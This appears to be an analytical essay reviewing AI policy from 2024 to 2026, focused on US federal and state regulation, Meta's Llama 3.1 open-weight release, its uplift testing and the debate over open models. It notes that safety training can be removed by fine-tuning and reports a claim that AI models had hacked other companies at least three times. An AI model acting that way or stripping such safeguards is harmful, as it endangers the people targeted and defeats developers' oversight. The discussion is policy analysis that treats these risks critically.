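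Trump went further on 2 June 2026 with an order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a government security review before release. He had postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared the order would weaken American competitiveness, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that the order explicitly rules out any licence or permit requirement. In the opening section of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House still praises Trump for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years. Trump was asking for the models themselves, while Biden had sought only companies' test results, but the main difference is that a company can refuse Trump's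 request.

### The attempt to override state laws

Neither July issue covered preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, which became the main federal dispute about AI in Trump's second term. Republicans in Congress first tried to use a budget bill to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump issued an executive order that criticised Colorado's AI Act by name and told his administration to work with Congress on a law overriding conflicting state rules, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2025). He needed Congress because a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported Wiener's response that SB 53 would make a good national standard.

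In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the bill would also write existing federal programmes into law. A safety group quoted in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

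Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) described three major proposals on frontier models: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None had passed by early December. Smith (2026) argued in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democratic gains in the November midterms could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

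### Number 39's forecasts

The newsletter mainly predicted that Trump might roll back requirements for reporting and safety testing and pause further regulation. He did end the reporting requirement. The prediction was less accurate on testing, which Biden's order had not directly required and which continued by agreement. His administration also went further than a pause by trying to stop the states from regulating AI.

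In February 2025, Vance, by then vice president, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The speech contradicted the view that he was an opponent of "Big Tech" rather than a deregulator.

The newsletter was right that military AI would accelerate, though this was easy to predict. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But the shift had begun under Biden. In November 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #44* reported that Anthropic and Palantir were already bringing Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies.

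Number 39 also judged that Andreessen's and Horowitz's interests were well aligned with a Trump administration on AI. That was correct, but it did not get them a federal law against state regulation. By April 2026 the pair had put $25 million into a political action committee for the midterms, while the industry was spending heavily to fight state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

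The suggestion that partisan division over AI safety might be an aberration is harder to judge. Number 44 correctly predicted that Trump would repeal the order immediately, but described it as reassuring that some of his allies, including Elon Musk and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had voiced fears about AI. Those allies did not prevent the repeal. Export controls, number 39's main example of agreement between the parties, also became less secure in December 2025, when Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

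Republican and Democratic voters have stayed closer together on AI regulation than their leaders have. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 68% of voters, including 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats, supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release, the Star-Telegram reported. The institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) gives a sample of 1,007 likely voters and a margin of error of 4.2 points. CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre which does not campaign on the issue, asked about AI programs that make decisions. It found 79% in favour of a compulsory government test before use, down from 81% in 2024, with slightly more support among Republicans than Democrats.

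## Llama 3.1 and the dispute over open weights

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, eight days after the Republican convention adopted its platform. Opponents of SB 1047 had been warning for weeks that the bill would end such releases. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay the same day as the release arguing that open models were safer than closed ones, and two federal agencies gave their own views within a week.

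### What Meta released

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) described three Meta text models, with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta trained the largest on 15.6 trillion tokens. About half the training data was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost 50 times as many as the largest Llama 2 model. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives the same figure: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

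Anyone could download the 405-billion-parameter model, but few people could run it. Its weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than the memory of a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Meta spread the model over 16 chips in two machines, and also published a way to save memory by storing many of the numbers less precisely.

The licence let people use, change and redistribute the models for free, with some conditions. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta. Developers could train other models on Llama's output, but had to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name if they distributed it. Meta also banned military uses and weapons development. Many programmers object to calling Llama "open source" because of conditions like these, and number 39 of the newsletter put the phrase in quotation marks.

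### Number 39's two claims

The newsletter called Llama 3.1 the world's largest open-weight model, which was wrong by total parameters. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion, while Arctic, released by the data company Snowflake in April 2024, has 480 billion, and Google's earlier Switch-C has 1.6 trillion. Arctic and Switch-C are sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Arctic uses about 17 billion, while Llama 3.1 uses all of its parameters. Llama 3.1 was therefore the largest dense open-weight model, and Meta had used roughly a hundred times as much computing to train it as Snowflake had used for Arctic. Computing was the more useful measure of size for a newsletter about AI risk, but the writers did not say which measure they meant.

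The claim that it was the first open-weight model with frontier capabilities holds up better. These are some of the scores that Meta published, in per cent:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
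| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |

Llama 3.1 beat the January version of GPT-4 on 14 of the 16 tests in Meta's comparison, and beat GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May, on nine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before Llama 3.1, was clearly ahead on graduate-level science. Meta chose the tests, and they covered only text, although GPT-4o and Claude could also interpret images. Even so, no earlier open-weight model had come this close to the best closed ones. The phrase was originally Meta's, and Transformer attributed it to the company, but the Center for AI Safety stated it as fact.

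### Testing for help with attacks

Meta ran two studies of "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

To test whether Llama 3.1 would help people carry out cyberattacks, Meta recruited 62 of its own staff, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each first attempted a simulated hacking challenge with internet access only, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Neither group improved significantly with the model. Everyone used the model second, so practice should have made it look more helpful than it was, which strengthens the result a little. But with 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

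In Meta's test for chemical and biological weapons, teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams had only the internet, and the rest also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. They found no significant difference between the teams with Llama 3 and those without it, and Meta concluded that the release carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

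Meta also tested whether the two larger models could carry out a ransomware attack on their own against a machine with known weaknesses. The models were good at finding open network services, but they never broke in during 43 attempts.

These were serious tests by the standards of 2024, and the internet was the right comparison. But they measured only what people could do in a few hours with the model as Meta supplied it and the tools available that summer. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model on specialist data, connect it to better tools, and keep trying for years. If participants used a version that still refused some requests, the results are also weak evidence about a copy without those refusals. It would be more reassuring if the model failed because it didn't know enough virology, since removing refusals doesn't add that knowledge.

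Meta's other main safeguard, Llama Guard 3, was even easier to avoid, because it works only if the person running Llama switches it on. It is a separate model that screens requests and answers. It cut harmful English responses by 86% but roughly doubled the number of harmless requests refused.

### Zuckerberg's case and the replies

In his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook the commercial versions of Unix. He expected AI to develop the same way, and Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025. But Linux has thousands of contributors, who can read its source code, find a flaw and send in a correction. Nobody can read the 405 billion numbers that make up the largest Llama 3.1 model in this way. Outsiders also can't easily contribute to a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars,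 so Llama's future depended on Meta's willingness to pay.

He then argued that open models suit developers, who can fine-tune them for their own needs, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and avoid dependence on a supplier who might raise prices or change the product. He wrote that running Llama 3.1 cost about half as much as using GPT-4o. The benefit to developers was his strongest argument, and the replies to it mostly concern whether the benefits would last. A company that has built its products on Llama can keep the old weights forever, but it still depends on Meta for the next model.

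Zuckerberg was open about how releasing Llama's weights served Meta's interests. Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it little revenue, and it wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology, as it had depended on Apple's for mobile phones. These reasons made the policy credible in 2024, but they also meant that Meta might abandon it if its business changed.

On safety, Zuckerberg claimed that "open source AI will be safer than the alternatives" because outsiders could examine it. Number 38 of the newsletter contained evidence for this. Researchers had tested their circuit breakers defence by training it into the smallest Llama 3 model, which they could do only because they had the weights. But the same access lets other people remove defences. Transformer pointed out that Zuckerberg promised to reduce risks before release without acknowledging that undoing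 such measures is trivial.

On deliberate misuse, he argued that governments and large institutions would have more computing power than criminals and could hold them in check "as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models". This is plausible for software, where a defender with more computing power can find and repair flaws first. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a government with a better model still needs months to test and manufacture a vaccine.

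Finally, Zuckerberg argued that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal weights small enough to fit on a portable drive. He said it would mainly deny access to American startups, universities and allies. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, replied that "his solution is to just give it to them for free". Stealing weights takes skill, can fail, and gets harder as companies improve their security, whereas publishing them gives them to every government at once, and to small groups that have no spies. Zuckerberg was right that poor security weakens the case for closed models, but the obvious remedy is better security.

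### The two federal agencies

The staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had published a post on open weights on 10 July. Number 39 linked to it without describing its contents. Jung (2024), in *Comments of Andy Jung TechFreedom At the FTC Open Commission Meeting*, quoted its main points. The FTC staff wrote that open-weight models could encourage innovation and competition, lower costs, and improve privacy by running on people's own devices, but could also make spam and scams cheaper to produce.

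Jung, a lawyer at a think tank, concluded that the FTC's existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices were a better way to regulate such models than SB 1047, which he said would create an agency to license them. The bill would not have done that, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explicitly ruled out that reading six weeks earlier in *SB 1047* (2024). The FTC's powers are also poorly suited to the disasters the bill addressed, since they mostly let the agency act against companies that mislead or injure consumers.

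Lina Khan, the FTC's chair, spoke at Y Combinator two days after Meta's release. In the speech, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024), she praised open-weight models for freeing startups from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers". But she noted that criminals were already using AI to clone voices and make sexual images of people without their consent, and that a restrictive licence could stop developers from competing. She also warned about "open-first, closed-later" strategies, in which a company uses openness to attract developers and closes its product once they depend on it. Her example was Meta, which the FTC was suing. Meta had let other companies build apps that connected to Facebook, then cut off those that became rivals.

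The Commerce Department published its report on 30 July, the day after number 39 came out. Biden's order had requested it, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, wrote it after receiving 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) judged models by marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what closed models and older technologies already pose. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act, if necessary by restricting access.

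So an order that the Republicans had accused of hindering innovation produced a recommendation not to restrict open-weight models. The agency acknowledged that evidence of a model's danger might appear only after its release, when it would be too late to restrict it. One remedy it proposed was to track how long open models take to match the abilities of the best closed ones. If the delay is long enough, closed models can serve as an early warning.

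In September 2025 the FTC removed its staff's post from its website, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. The removal was odd because the Trump administration's AI action plan, published two months earlier, had encouraged companies to release open-weight models.

### How close Llama 3.1 came to the legal thresholds

Training Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38% of the 10^26 that would have triggered SB 1047 or the reporting rule in Biden's order. That was 3.8 times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. Developers of such models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, and the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to them.

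In its August letter, a16z wrongly measured Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and, probably, GPT-4 against SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold did not apply to Llama 3.1, because Meta had trained it from scratch. Even a company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with that many operations would have been outside the bill, because Llama 3.1 itself was not a covered model.

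The firm had better grounds for saying that this would change. It cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to Llama 3.1 would have passed 10^26 operations after about eight months. It would probably have met the bill's cost condition too. Meta used about 31 million H100 hours to train the 405-billion-parameter model, so a model trained with 10^26 operations would have needed around 81 million. That many hours would cost more than $100 million at any price above $1.25 an hour, and cloud companies charged more than that in 2024. Meta, which was not a startup, would then have had to assess what other people might do with derivatives of its model.

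In practice, Meta's open models grew differently. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token. By the rule of thumb, which counts only the parameters in use, Meta would have had to train it on about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, some 25 times as many as it used for Llama 3.1. Later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, add to the total number of operations. Still, SB 1047's original threshold might well have missed a model far more capable than any that existed when Wiener wrote the bill.

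### Meta closes its models, then reopens them

The first well-known test of Meta's licence came on 1 November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an earlier Llama model with 13 billion parameters for military intelligence work. Meta replied that this broke its rules and that one outdated model hardly mattered given China's own spending on AI. Both points were fair, and the episode is weak evidence of harm, since the model was small and Chinese companies had comparable ones. But it shows that Meta could not enforce its ban on military use, as critics of open weights had predicted. A few days later Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

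In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened, because of the risks of superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, saw this as a sign that the company might retreat from open releases. Meta then kept its next leading models closed.

Meta changed direction again on 10 August 2026, with a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and another essay by Zuckerberg. Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that he now put more emphasis on power, arguing that if a few companies or governments controlled superintelligence, everyone else would be worse off. He also defended distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". The Trump administration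 was promising to stop Chinese companies from doing this to American models. Reuters added, in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026), that Zuckerberg wanted the United States to lower barriers to open models so that they could compete with China's.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable, and called for governments to pause advanced AI development. His objection applied to closed models as much as to open ones, but a developer can withdraw a closed model if it discovers such behaviour.

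Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model can run on Apple's most powerful desktop computers, whereas few individuals could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own hardware. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training and checked it against its internal risk framework. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) says the release came with tools for further fine-tuning. Those tools are useful to honest developers, but fine-tuning is also the usual way to remove safety training. Meta's current policy is to release the weights of some powerful models after its own checks, without promising to release them all.

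### The gap between open and closed models

By then the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open ranked first among American ones. Open models had not overtaken closed ones the way Linux had overtaken Unix.

Zuckerberg's prediction about Llama was wrong. Meta fell behind its closed competitors and then behind Chinese developers of open models. He had also expected American openness to preserve a lead over China, but Chinese companies now make the most capable open models. In its letter opposing SB 1047, a16z had warned that China was catching up quickly. China took the lead in open models even though the bill never became law.

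Khan's warning was partly right. Meta did close its best models, but it had not dominated the market first, and it later reopened some of them. The critics were right that safeguards and licence terms would not bind people who had the weights. Llama 3.1's release could not show whether their larger fear, of catastrophic misuse, was justified, because Meta's tests suggested the model was too weak to be much help.
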